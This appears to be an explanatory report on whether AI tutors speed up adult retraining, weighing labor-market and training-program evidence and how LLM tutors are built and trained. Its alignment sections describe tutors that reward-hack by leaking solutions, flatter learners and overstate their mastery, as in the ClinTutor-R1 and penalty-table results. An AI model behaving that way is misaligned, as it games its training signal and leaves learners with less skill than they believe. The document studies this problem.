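# AI tutors in adult retraining: whether they speed it up, and how they could fail the learner

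## What the question means: retraining, tutoring and a tutor's aims

AI tutors are programs that teach one person at a time. They set problems, answer questions, comment on the learner's attempts and choose what comes next. Retraining means teaching an adult the skills of a different job, or of a job that has changed, usually over weeks or months. People who lose work to automation may need a lot of it, and a cheap tutor that works at any hour could speed it up. Whether it does depends partly on how people learn and partly on the labor market. It is also a question for AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems come to do things their makers and users did not intend, because a tutor can score well on the measures its makers chose while the learner acquires less skill than she thinks.

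A hypothetical payroll clerk of 50, whose employer has abolished her position, wants to become a help-desk technician. She spends her evenings studying with an AI tutor for CompTIA's A+, an entry-level IT support certificate. Plenty of people are in her situation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026), projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, the most of any major occupational group, partly because of automation tools, including AI. The Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects a 15.9 percent fall in the number of payroll clerks, a much steeper decline than for the group as a whole. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, count 6.1 million American workers whose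 jobs are highly exposed to AI and who would struggle to change jobs because of low savings, age, a sparse local job market or skills that transfer badly. Most of them do clerical and administrative work, and 86 percent are women.

### From access to earnings

Several steps lie between getting a login to the tutor and earning a technician's wage. The clerk has to use the tutor, gain enough skill from it to pass the exams, and earn a certificate that helps her find a job that pays.

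People often use AI tutors in ways their designers did not intend. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analyzed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations in four courses. Teachers had designed the tutors for sustained dialogue, but students mainly used them to get answers. Students used optional tutors mostly around deadlines, and when a tutor was built into the course, they copied in assignment questions word for word and asked for solutions. Someone retraining after losing a job has a stronger reason to learn the skill than a student with an essay due, but may also be in more of a hurry.

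An hour of use is also not the same as an hour of practice. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) separates the kind of help a system offers from how much of the thinking the learner does. A learner given hints can click through them passively, while a learner given a finished answer can check every line.

CompTIA's *A+ Core 1 & 2* describes two exams, each 90 minutes long with up to 90 questions. The passing scores are 675 and 700 on a scale that goes up to 900. Some questions are performance-based, meaning that the candidate carries out a task instead of picking an answer. CompTIA recommends a year of hands-on experience beforehand, but says its own beginner courses take between 25 and 60 hours. The exams test only a sample of the skill, so a candidate with a good memory can probably pass with less skill than an employer would like.

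The certificate can help the clerk get this work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Support Specialists*, a high school diploma plus relevant IT certifications may be enough. The occupation has about 50,500 openings a year, all from people leaving. It is shrinking, in part because employers use chatbots for troubleshooting, but more slowly than the occupation the clerk is leaving.

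The median user support specialist earned $61,860 in 2025, against $58,260 for a payroll clerk, but a newcomer will probably start below the median. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, about 49 percent were earning at least as much as before.

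A good result early in this chain can shrink to almost nothing by the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tutor raises the pass rate by ten percentage points among people who use it, and that half of those with access do use it. A hundred people with access would then earn five extra certificates. If one in five of those certificates leads to a job the holder would not otherwise have found, that is one extra job per hundred people. The tutor would have taught people something, but an evaluation that counted only jobs would very likely not detect that.

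### What "faster" can mean

"Speeding up retraining" can mean that a learner reaches the same level of skill in fewer weeks, has more skill after the same number of weeks, or starts a job earlier. People often switch between these meanings, but evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

We can only show that a learner reached the same skill sooner if the standard stays fixed. If the tutor decides when she is ready, an early finish may only reflect a lower standard. It is easier to fix the time and measure the skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses this design. Students with AI access learned more in the same amount of time, and the advantage appeared on tests taken without the AI, both immediately and a week later.

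How soon a learner gets a new job depends on many things a tutor doesn't affect, such as exam dates, local vacancies and how employers view a 50-year-old applicant. If a tutor cut a 40-hour course to 30 hours, a clerk who studies ten hours a week would finish one week sooner. That is worthwhile, but a slow job search could delay the new job by more than a week.

### Two kinds of tutor

"AI tutor" can mean two different technologies. An intelligent tutoring system is a program with hand-built lessons and an explicit model of what the learner knows. For the A+ course, it might list skills such as assigning a network address or diagnosing a failed disk, and keep a running estimate of the probability that the clerk has each one, called a mastery estimate. An LLM tutor converses through a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It can reply to a question in the clerk's own muddled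 words, and may or may not keep a separate record of her skills.

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that the builders of AutoTutor, an early system, had to write every feedback rule and every piece of subject knowledge by hand, while a developer today can make a fluent tutor from a single prompt. These newer tutors often lack a learner model. Only 20 of the 88 studies of LLM tutoring that the researchers coded had an explicit one.

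*Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), which concerns schoolchildren, compared a language model with a program built to track learners' knowledge over time. It concludes that LLMs are unlikely to match the gains of older intelligent tutoring systems unless developers combine them with proper learner models. This prediction is based on how well one model tracked learners in an existing dataset, and a trial with actual learners could overturn it. But it is a reason not to assume that those systems' results apply to LLM tutors.

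### Performance, learning and what trials measure

An observer watching the clerk practice sees her assisted performance, which is how well she does while the AI tutor is available. This is a poor guide to what she will be able to do later. Soderstrom and Bjork's *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of research on this distinction, found that performance during training is often an unreliable measure of long-term learning. A familiar example, also used in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025), is the student who crams the night before a test, does well and then cannot recall or apply the material.

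Retrieving a fact from memory or finding one's own error makes practice slower and more annoying, but often makes the learning last longer. Psychologists call these conditions desirable difficulties. Tutoring software that removes the annoyance may also remove some of the learning.

Finding out what the clerk has learned therefore requires testing her without the AI, preferably days or more after practice. The test should include problems she has not met before, such as a laptop that fails to connect for an unfamiliar reason.

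There are good reasons to test the clerk without AI. She cannot take a chatbot into the exam, and if chatbots handle the routine faults, the calls that reach a human technician will tend to be the ones the chatbot could not solve. It is still fair to object that she will surely have AI at work. Under the softer standard in *Agentivism* (2026), a theory of learning with AI, the learner should later be able to explain, adapt or apply what she did, with less support or none.

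Even a well-chosen test cannot show by itself that the tutor made the difference, because people who choose to use a tutor may be keener or have more free time than people who do not. A randomized trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who receives the tutor, so in a large enough trial the groups differ on average only in that. The trial measures the effect of whatever the researchers assigned, which is often an offer. *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, a summary of 56 randomized US studies by the AI company Anthropic, reports that being offered a training slot raises employment by two to three percentage points, a figure that includes people who never took up the offer. Similarly, researchers can assign a tutor that gives hints, but they cannot assign how much learners think, and Fan found no study that had done so. If learners who asked for explanations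 did better than those who asked for answers, they may simply have been stronger learners to begin with.

Trials usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose clerks who study without the tutor average 650 on the first A+ exam, with an SD of 80, and clerks who study with it average 674. The difference is 24 points, and

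24 ÷ 80 = 0.3 SD.

If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the share who reach the passing score of 675 rises from about 38 percent to about 50 percent. The practical gain is large, even though the effect sounds small, because the passing score is near the average. If the passing score were 850, hardly anyone in either group would pass.

Converting an effect size into time saved requires knowing how fast people learn without the tutor. A 24-point effect is worth two weeks if they gain 12 points a week at that stage, but six weeks if they gain 4. Any weakness in the test also affects the effect size. Yan and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools and found an effect size of 0.7. They think this probably reflects success on the immediate task more than learning.

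### Alignment failure in tutoring

In AI safety, alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people relying on it want. An alignment failure in tutoring occurs when the tutor systematically pursues something other than the learner's lasting skill, such as her approval, her continued use of the product or her completion of the course. A tutor "pursues" a result if its training or deployment has favored behavior that brings that result about, whether or not the tutor has desires.

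Suppose the tutor tells the clerk that the port number for encrypted web traffic is 434, when it is 443. This is an ordinary factual mistake that serves no goal, and anyone with a reference table can catch it. Now suppose the vendor has tuned the tutor to raise the share of learners who finish each module, and it gives her the answer whenever she slows down. Everything it tells her may be true, but the fault will recur with every learner who slows down, because giving answers is a good way to get modules finished.

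Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, similarly distinguish factual error from systematically backing away from correcting the student. They call a tutor educationally safe to the extent that it avoids raising the risk of lasting misconceptions, misplaced confidence and overreliance.

*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports this problem in training a tutor for groups of clinical students. When the reward emphasized whether the group eventually reached the right diagnosis, the tutor began revealing the diagnosis too early. Rewards that emphasized friendliness could make it overly agreeable. The fault changed with the reward, which is decent evidence that the reward caused it. AI researchers call the general pattern reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) defines as exploiting gaps in an evaluation to score highly without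 fulfilling the real objective.

A tutor can also learn the wrong aim from learners' preferences. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025), a study of AI-generated programming hints, notes that learners often prefer convenience to teaching value. It also notes that preference training, in which developers train a model on judgements of which reply is better, generally relies on users' opinions. Even if a tutor is well trained, a company that earns a fee for each certificate has some reason to set it up to cram learners for exams.

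The best reason to keep a separate name for this problem, rather than call it all bad product quality, is that the remedies differ. A more knowledgeable model will get fewer port numbers wrong, but it will not necessarily be better at holding back an answer. As Adak and colleagues point out, training a model for correctness tends to produce one that gives the whole solution. Kasneci and Kasneci consider a version of the opposing view, that no separate name is needed.

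A harder problem is that the clerk may not share the goal in the definition. She needs a job, and might reasonably care more about the certificate than the skill. A tutor that gives her exam tips when she asks does what she wants, but it fails her if it leads her to believe that the tips have taught her a technician's skills.

The failure takes three main forms. Sycophantic feedback is shifted toward what the clerk hopes to hear and away from what her work deserves. Overstated mastery is a mastery estimate higher than her success rate on an unassisted test. Dependence means that she performs well with the AI and markedly worse without it.

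## What adult retraining achieves without AI tutors, and where the time goes

Some retraining programs have raised people's earnings for years without any AI tutor, though many others have achieved little. One of the most successful prepares people for the A+ certificate, which the payroll clerk is studying for. A tutor mainly speeds up instruction, so how much it can help depends on how far instruction explains the good results and how much of the time between layoff and new job is spent on instruction.

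### Training aimed at one industry

The best results come from sectoral programs, which train people for well-paid jobs in a single industry such as IT or health care. Staff screen applicants for motivation and basic skills before training, then help graduates find work with employers the staff know. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized trials with 6,465 participants, most of whom had low incomes and no college degree. Each trial compared eligible applicants who were offered a place with a control group who were not. In the year after training, those offered a place earned 14 to 38 percent more than the control group. The table gives the paper's figures for each trial.

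| Evaluation | Length of training | Earnings effect in year 2 | Latest effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four sites) | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% gain | 12% gain in about year 6 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three programs) | 2 to about 20 weeks | 29% gain | No later figure |
| Year Up (ages 18 to 24) | 6 months of classes, then a 6-month internship | 38% gain | 34% gain in year 5 |
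| Project Quest (health care) | 1 to 3 years | Modest loss, with most people still studying | 15% gain in year 11 |

People earned more mainly because they got better jobs. In years two and three, WorkAdvance raised earnings by 13 percent but increased the number of quarters in which people worked by only 5 percent. Year Up raised the share of young people with a job paying at least $15 an hour from 15 to 46 percent. Programs that only place people quickly in any available job would not produce this pattern.

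Results vary a lot around these averages, though. WorkAdvance tried one model at four nonprofits. Per Scholas, which teaches IT in the Bronx and has also hosted a trial of a tutoring system, raised earnings by 31 percent in years two and three. St. Nicks Alliance in Brooklyn had no effect. The other two sites, in Oklahoma and Ohio, had gains in between that could have been due to chance.

By year seven, only Per Scholas still had a clear effect on average earnings. Kanengiser and Schaberg (2022), in *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years*, report average earnings there of $40,494 for people offered a place and $35,651 for the control group. St. Nicks raised the share of people earning at least $40,000 by 7.5 percentage points, but this result passes only a lenient statistical test, which a program with no effect would pass one time in ten. The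 four sites together show a gain of $1,909 a year, which the US Department of Labor's review of the same trial, *Employment and earnings effects of the WorkAdvance demonstration after seven years*, attributes to the large effect at Per Scholas.

St. Nicks trained people for pest control and environmental cleanup and got more of them into those jobs, but Katz and colleagues found that the jobs paid about as much as the ones people would have found anyway. Even good teaching won't raise earnings much if the occupation is badly chosen. The clerk faces the same risk, since the median user support specialist earns only $3,600 a year more than the median payroll clerk.

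### Ten years at Per Scholas

In the first of two randomized trials at Per Scholas, people trained for CompTIA's A+ certificate for 15 weeks, at 30 to 35 hours a week. That is 450 to 525 hours, compared with 25 to 60 for CompTIA's own beginner courses. Those hours included lessons on interviewing and managing time, and many graduates then did an internship refurbishing old computers. In the second trial, part of WorkAdvance, the offer of a place raised the share of people with a relevant certificate from 8 to 54 percent.

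The research organization MDRC, which evaluated WorkAdvance, published ten-year results in 2025. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder that paid for the long-term follow-up, gives the figures for the Bronx site in its *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). People offered a place earned 14 percent more than the control group in year seven and 15 percent more in year eight. The gain fell to 6 percent in year nine and 5 percent in year ten, and neither is statistically significant. Over the whole decade, people offered a place earned about $42,000 more than the control group, for a program that costs roughly $8,000 per participant in 2025 dollars.

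The late decline may not be real, because people's earnings spread out as they get older, which makes the difference between two groups harder to measure precisely. But the control group's average rose by about $3,500 between years eight and nine while the other group's rose by about $500, which looks like catching up. Even if the control group did catch up, eight years of higher pay is a very good return on 15 weeks.

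It is less clear that the clerk could expect the same. Participants in the second trial were 31 on average, 87 percent were male, and all were unemployed or in low-wage work. A 14 percent gain on $36,000 is about $5,000. The clerk is 50 and comes from a much better-paid occupation, so she may need retraining just to avoid a pay cut. Both trials also took place at the same site, and a trial at Per Scholas branches outside New York is still under way.

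### Where training did little

Newer sectoral programs have had mixed results. Katz and colleagues describe one for manufacturing workers in Illinois that raised earnings by 28 percent in the second year. Three health care programs with six to eight months of training had no detectable effect on earnings after three years. They added little training beyond what the control groups found on their own, and they seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs. A community college program in Arizona, which focused on longer health degrees, greatly increased the number of people with credentials but had not raised earnings after three years. Three years may be too early to judge, because Project Quest's trainees took four years to show clearly higher earnings. MDRC acknowledges in a synthesis of the evidence that the effects of sectoral programs "have not been large or consistent across all programs."

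Most Americans who retrain with public money do so through ordinary federal programs, which fund many kinds of course. The most ambitious test of these programs is Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018), which covered 28 randomly chosen areas of the country. Researchers randomly divided jobseekers into three groups. The first could get basic services, one-on-one help from staff and funding for training. For 15 months, the second could get everything except the training money, and the third only the basic services.

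In a Brookings Institution commentary, *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, Jacobs (2025) cites this trial as a reason for skepticism about retraining. One-on-one counseling improved employment and earnings, but access to training funds produced no gain within 30 months. Wilson (2019), writing for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for more investment in training, objects that the trial was not designed to show whether vocational training works.

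The objection is a good one, although the National Skills Coalition has an obvious interest in the matter. People in the first group could decline to train, and people in the second could still train if they found other funding. As an invented example, suppose 40 percent of the first group trained and 30 percent of the second. If training raised a person's earnings by $4,000 a year, the average difference between the groups would be only $400, because only one person in ten trained as a result of the offer, and a trial could easily miss a difference that small. Thirty months is also short for someone who spends the first 12 of them in class. The trial is decent evidence that a little more federal training money did not do much for jobseekers as a whole, but weak evidence about how a course affects the person who takes it.

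International reviews are a bit more favorable. *Labour market effects of training programmes in the EU* (Di Pietro, 2025) pools 379 estimates from 103 studies and finds that training is moderately effective on average, with larger effects in the longer term. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) summarizes more than 200 studies from around the world. According to Katz and colleagues, its later version shows that skill-building programs have longer-lasting effects than programs that push people quickly into jobs.

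Training may be less effective at large scale, however. According to VoxDev, a website on development economics, large government vocational programs raise employment by two percentage points or less, compared with four for the average program. Small programs often do much better, possibly because it is hard to maintain the quality of training and close ties with employers when there are thousands of trainees.

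### Who gets into training

In 2023, about 70 percent of people who left the core US federal programs had jobs two quarters later, and about the same share had jobs after four quarters. Jacobs points out that nobody compared them with a control group. People who look for training tend to find work even without it. In the Per Scholas trial, 75 percent of the control group had jobs in the third year without going through the program.

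Randomization deals with this inside a trial, but it doesn't make the participants typical. Per Scholas turns away applicants who seem unlikely to finish and those who could easily find a good job without help. The trial randomized only applicants who had passed this screening, so it gives a fair estimate for them but little evidence about anyone else. If an AI tutor is open to anyone with a login, its users will include many people Per Scholas would have rejected.

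When training was not randomly assigned, researchers can match each trainee to a similar person who did not train. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) does this with US federal records from 2012 to 2024, comparing trainees with jobseekers who received only help with their job search. For people from occupations whose tasks AI could do, the return to training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. The revised paper attributes this mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills that complement AI.

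The first version, from August 2025, covered the years up to 2023 and had as its main result a single average gain of $1,470 a quarter. Hyman and colleagues emphasized that trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. They also found that the gains came largely from the most recent years, and suggested that employers give more weight to a training certificate when they are short of applicants. Both versions give the clerk some reason to reconsider her plan, since AI can already do part of a help-desk technician's job.

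A return of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, more than twice what the randomized trial found at Per Scholas in years two and three, which is reason to doubt the estimate. The August version included only people who had earnings in all six quarters it examined, three before training and three after, so it excluded anyone who trained and then failed to find work. Caseworkers also decide who may enter federal training. Hyman and colleagues regard these decisions as partly random, but a caseworker with a limited budget may well favor applicants who seem likely to succeed, and not everything a caseworker notices in an interview is in the records.

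Matching can also give discouraging results. Jacobs describes a national study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Program participants had clearly lower employment than similar displaced workers in the first couple of years, and after four years they still worked less and earned slightly less. By contrast, the Rockwool Foundation's *Classroom training assists jobseekers exposed to globalisation to find their way back* reports a benefit for workers in Denmark hit by a similar shock.

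### Earnings lost during training

The time people spent in class was probably part of the trouble in the trade program. Someone who trains full time can't work full time, and economists count the wages she gives up as a cost of training, which for many trainees is the largest cost.

In the first Per Scholas trial, people offered a place earned $19,343 on average in the second year, 32 percent more than the control group. Because they had fallen behind while training, they earned only 15 percent more over both years together, a difference that could have been due to chance. At Project Quest, where courses lasted up to three years, trainees earned less than the control group for two years. The August version of Hyman and colleagues' paper leaves out earnings lost during training, since it compares people's earnings before they enter a program with their earnings after they leave.

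A faster course would help most directly here. Suppose the clerk switches from evening study to full-time training for 15 weeks, and so gives up $12,000 she could have earned from temporary office work at $800 a week. If the technician's job then pays $3,600 a year more than the job she would otherwise have found, she needs three years and four months to earn the money back. If a tutor halves the course, she gives up $6,000 and breaks even in half the time, a noticeable difference at 50, with perhaps 15 years of work left.

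The time saved could also change who retrains. Jacobs argues that people without savings may sensibly refuse retraining even when the course is free, because they can't go months without pay. More of them could take a course that was shorter or that fit around a job.

### From layoff to job, in weeks

Instruction is only one stage between losing a job and starting another. Suppose the clerk takes 40 weeks: 4 to choose a program, get through its screening and enroll, 15 to take the course, 3 to sit two exams, and 18 to find work. The 15 weeks come from Per Scholas, and the other numbers are invented.

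If a tutor halves the instruction, she saves 7.5 weeks, and

7.5 ÷ 40 = 0.19.

The whole process gets about 19 percent shorter. Even a tutor that taught her everything overnight would shorten it by only 37.5 percent, because the other 25 weeks would remain.

If she studied ten hours a week in the evenings, the 450 hours of instruction that Per Scholas fits into 15 weeks would take 45 weeks. The whole process would last 70 weeks, and halving the instruction would shorten it by 32 percent. If she needed only a 60-hour course, instruction at the same pace would take 6 weeks out of 31, and halving it would save less than 10 percent. AI tutors could therefore save the most time for people who must learn a lot in their spare time. These calculations assume that each stage begins after the previous one ends, but many people start applying for jobs before they finish a course.

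A program's timetable can also cancel out the time a tutor saves. A learner who finishes early in a class that moves together has to wait for the others, and Year Up's six-month internship would last six months however quickly its students learned the classroom material. A good tutor might save time elsewhere by preventing a failed exam, but if a bad one sent the clerk to the exam too soon, the wait for a second attempt might be longer than the time the tutor had saved.

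In the WorkAdvance trial, the slow part often seems to come after the course. Pooled across the four sites, people offered a place earned less than the control group for the first two quarters. Their earnings relative to the control group then kept rising until about the seventh quarter, well after most of them would have finished training. They presumably spent some of that time finding a first job and some moving up to a better one. A tutor that teaches the A+ material faster would let earnings start rising some weeks earlier, but there is no obvious reason why they would then rise faster.

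### What a tutor leaves out

The successful programs combine instruction with a lot of other help. Taylor (2026), in *Disentangling the impact of Active Labour Market Programmes*, explains that when a program delivers classes, careers advice and job-search support together, researchers using the usual methods of pooling studies struggle to tell which part works. If placement produced most of the benefit at Per Scholas, a tutor would speed up the less important part of the program.

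At first, the WorkAdvance sites in Oklahoma and Ohio tried to put about half of their participants straight into jobs without training. Staff thought this worked poorly, and from late 2012 almost everyone trained before looking for a job. Katz and colleagues found that the later participants at both sites gained more. But nobody randomized the change, the sites were also getting more experienced, and the differences are not statistically significant. Together with the international finding that the effects of skill-building programs last longer, this evidence makes it unlikely that placement services explain the whole gain. Instruction probably matters, and probably works best in combination with the other services.

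An AI tutor does not supply the rest of the program, though it could help the clerk write a résumé or rehearse an interview. Screening is harder to replace because it keeps out people who would drop out and gives employers some assurance about those who get in. Employers also help Per Scholas decide what to teach. Katz and colleagues think its move from computer repair to a wider range of IT skills may be one reason it succeeded in both trials, a decade apart. A tutor that teaches the published exam objectives would make such changes only when the exam changed.

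Placement depends on trust that a program has built up over years. Staff at a sectoral program vouch for graduates whom an employer might otherwise ignore, and they stay in touch after the hire to sort out problems. Katz and colleagues suggest that this helps people overcome discrimination and a lack of contacts. A 50-year-old former payroll clerk applying for her first IT job could use that kind of help, but a chatbot has no particular standing with an employer in her town, however many people it has taught.

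Cheap tutoring might even make placement harder. When a program helps one applicant into a job, another may lose it, and a trial that compares individuals will still show a gain. Katz and colleagues cite a large French experiment with job-search assistance, in which this displacement was substantial where unemployment was high but absent where it was low. Sectoral programs limit the problem by staying fairly small and picking occupations where employers are short of people. If a tutor helped an extra 50,000 people a year pass the A+, they would nearly equal the number of yearly openings in computer support, and many of them would be competing for the same jobs.

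## How an AI tutor chooses what to do and how it is trained

An AI tutor works with the learner one exchange at a time. Adak and colleagues describe tutoring as a loop in which the tutor estimates what the learner knows from what she has just done, uses the estimate to choose its next move, and treats her response as new evidence.

### One exchange with the clerk

Suppose the tutor asks the payroll clerk what has probably gone wrong when an office PC can't reach the internet and its network address is 169.254.10.5. She answers that the DNS server, which turns website names into addresses, is down. But the PC has probably failed to reach a DHCP server, which hands out addresses. Windows gives itself an address beginning with 169.254 when no server supplies one.

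The tutor now has to work out why she was wrong. She may have mixed up two abbreviations, or she may have no idea what a 169.254 address means. One wrong answer fits either explanation, so a careful tutor would lower its estimate of her mastery a little and look for more evidence.

Then the tutor picks an action. It could ask her what DNS does, to help tell a mix-up from a gap in her knowledge. It could hint that the first two numbers matter, work through a similar fault from start to finish, correct her, or just give the answer. It could also switch to a different exercise, which seems to have helped in a high-school trial of adaptive sequencing that Adak and colleagues cite.

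The tutor must also put the action into words. An LLM tutor often does all of this in a single step, generating the reply, so it can be hard to tell whether a bad reply came from a wrong guess about the clerk or a poor choice of action.

Suppose the tutor asks what DNS does, and the learner explains it correctly and then realizes that DHCP must be causing the fault. The tutor's estimate of her mastery should go up. If the tutor had instead asked whether DHCP or DNS hands out addresses, a correct answer should barely change the estimate, because she had a 50% chance of guessing it.

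All of this works only if learners' messages show something of what they understand, and a message that only asks for the answer shows little. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports that only 14.5 percent of students' messages to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's LLM tutor, contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

### Hand-built, prompted and trained tutors

In an intelligent tutoring system, people make most of these decisions in advance. Lynnette, which teaches linear equations, links each step of a solution to one or more skills, tells the student at once whether the step is right, and gives hints on request. Systems like this often update their mastery estimates with a formula such as Bayesian Knowledge Tracing. For such a system to handle the clerk's problem, someone would have to write down that a 169.254 address suggests a DHCP problem, list the likely wrong answers,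 and write a hint for each.

A developer who prompts a general model to tutor writes only a few instructions, such as to ask guiding questions and withhold the answer. The model can respond to mistakes that nobody foresaw, but it may still give away the whole solution. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) found that GPT-5 often did this when responding to students' mistakes.

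A model trained to teach starts as a general model. The developer then adjusts its parameters using examples of tutoring or a score for how well it tutors.

Few published LLM tutors combine a learner model, an action adapted to it, a teaching policy and a measured outcome. In their October 2026 audit of 88 studies, Adak and colleagues found all four in just nine, or 10.2 percent. They found an explicit teaching policy, such as a rule about when to give hints, in 70.5 percent. Twenty studies (22.7 percent) had an explicit learner model, and 14 of those used it to choose an action. The researchers coded doubtful cases as absent, and they covered only published research, so commercial products could look better or worse.

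Even a tutor with all the parts may not adapt much. The main finding of *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025), one of the nine studies, is that the language models it tested hardly adapted.

### Whether LLM tutors adapt to mistakes

Borchers and Shou took 75 moments from sessions in which parents helped their children use Lynnette. They described each moment to three language models and asked what the parent should say next. Then they removed one piece of information at a time, such as the child's errors or the skills involved, and checked whether the advice changed. A tutor that adapts to errors should give different advice when the errors are left out. The test produced 1,350 replies.

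In 15 comparisons, the only statistically significant change was in Llama3-70B's advice when it had no information about the child's errors. GPT-4o did not adapt significantly in any comparison, and its feedback tended to be too direct.

The test was strict, however. A model passed only if removing the information changed its advice by more than the typical difference between replies to randomly paired moments, so a model could have adjusted its advice noticeably and still failed. The study is decent evidence that these models did not adapt strongly, but it does little to show that they ignored the learner altogether.

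All three models date from 2024, and newer ones are good at noticing mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used an automated grader to score four recent commercial models on math tutoring dialogues. They scored 91.5 to 100 percent for recognizing that the student had made a mistake, 72.5 to 78 percent for locating it, and only 46.5 to 63.5 percent for giving the student a clear next step. These scores don't show whether the models adapt to each student, since a model can spot every error and still offer everyone the same kind of help.

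### Imitation

The simplest way to train an AI tutor is to show a model thousands of tutoring dialogues and adjust it to make the tutors' replies more probable. The model then learns to reproduce how those tutors teach, including their bad habits.

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on math dialogues in which crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students. GPT-4o graded the resulting replies out of ten, using a rubric that included accuracy, hints and encouragement. The small model scored 7.20 with a good prompt and no extra training, 4.73 after being trained to imitate the human tutors, and 8.93 after being trained to imitate GPT-4o.

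The human tutors often just told students to try again and occasionally got frustrated with them, so their replies were not ideal teaching material. But the tutors also had not been writing for GPT-4o's rubric, and GPT-4o may well overrate replies modeled on its own.

Imitation can also make a model worse at the subject, and a tutor that is worse at networking is not much use to the clerk, however well it phrases its questions. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained another small model to imitate simulated tutoring dialogues, and its score on a standard set of math problems fell from 75.4 to 66.0 percent.

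### Preference training

In preference training, the developer collects several possible replies to the same message, has a person or another model compare them, and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. The version that Scarlatos and colleagues used, direct preference optimization, pushes up the quantity

log [p(A) ÷ p₀(A)] − log [p(B) ÷ p₀(B)].

Here A is the preferred reply and B the rejected one. The model in training gives a reply the probability p, and a copy frozen at the start gives it the probability p₀. Dividing by p₀ means that training rewards only changes from the frozen copy. The added reward shrinks as the gap between A and B widens, so training pushes the model less and less to move further from its starting point.

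The result depends heavily on who does the judging. Instead of asking learners, who often prefer convenience, Scarlatos and colleagues scored each reply by averaging GPT-4o's rubric grade with the predicted chance that the student would answer correctly in the next turn. To take invented numbers, a reply to the clerk with a grade of 0.9 and a 60 percent chance of a correct answer would score

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

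A reply with a grade of 0.4 and an 80 percent chance would score 0.6. The difference of 0.15 is larger than the 0.1 the researchers required, so training would favor the reply that scored 0.75.

### Rewarding the next correct answer

No real students took part in this training. The predictions came from a simulated student, a model that estimates from the dialogue so far whether the student will get the next question right. Given one turn the student got right and one the student got wrong, the model assigns the higher probability to the right one about 76 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 played the students in the test dialogues, so this figure mostly measures how well one language model can predict another.

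The trained tutor raised the predicted chance of a correct next answer to 65 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o and 45 percent for the human tutors. It did this mainly by asking easier questions. In one example, a student must work out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total, while the trained tutor asked the student to divide $50 by 2.

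Breaking a problem into small steps is often good teaching, and in this case the trained tutor's question is arguably better. But a tutor that only asks the clerk questions she is almost certain to get right will not prepare her for an unfamiliar fault. A reward based only on the learner's next answer can't separate helpful small steps from questions that are too easy. The rubric is meant to discourage questions that are too easy, and it probably helps, but GPT-4o gave the trained tutor almost the same grade as it gave itself.

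Two volunteers who compared the replies also preferred the trained tutor on average, but they hardly agreed on which replies would lead to a correct answer. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

### Rewarding the whole session

Another option is to wait until the end of the session and score the tutoring as a whole. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had a tutor model discuss math problems with a simulated student, which was simply another language model, for up to 16 turns. Afterwards the student attempted the problem several times. AI judges also read the conversation and decided whether the tutor had been helpful without giving away the solution. The reward was

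share of correct attempts − penalty (if any judge objected).

If the penalty is 0.75, a tutor that dictates the solution, so that every learner attempt is correct, earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A tutor that gives only acceptable hints, and whose learners get 40 percent of attempts right, earns 0.4. Without the penalty, dictating the solution would earn 1.

The table shows results on 500 new problems. "Gain" is the rise in the simulated student's success rate after talking to the tutor. A different AI judge decided whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

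| Tutor | Gain (percentage points) | Sessions with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
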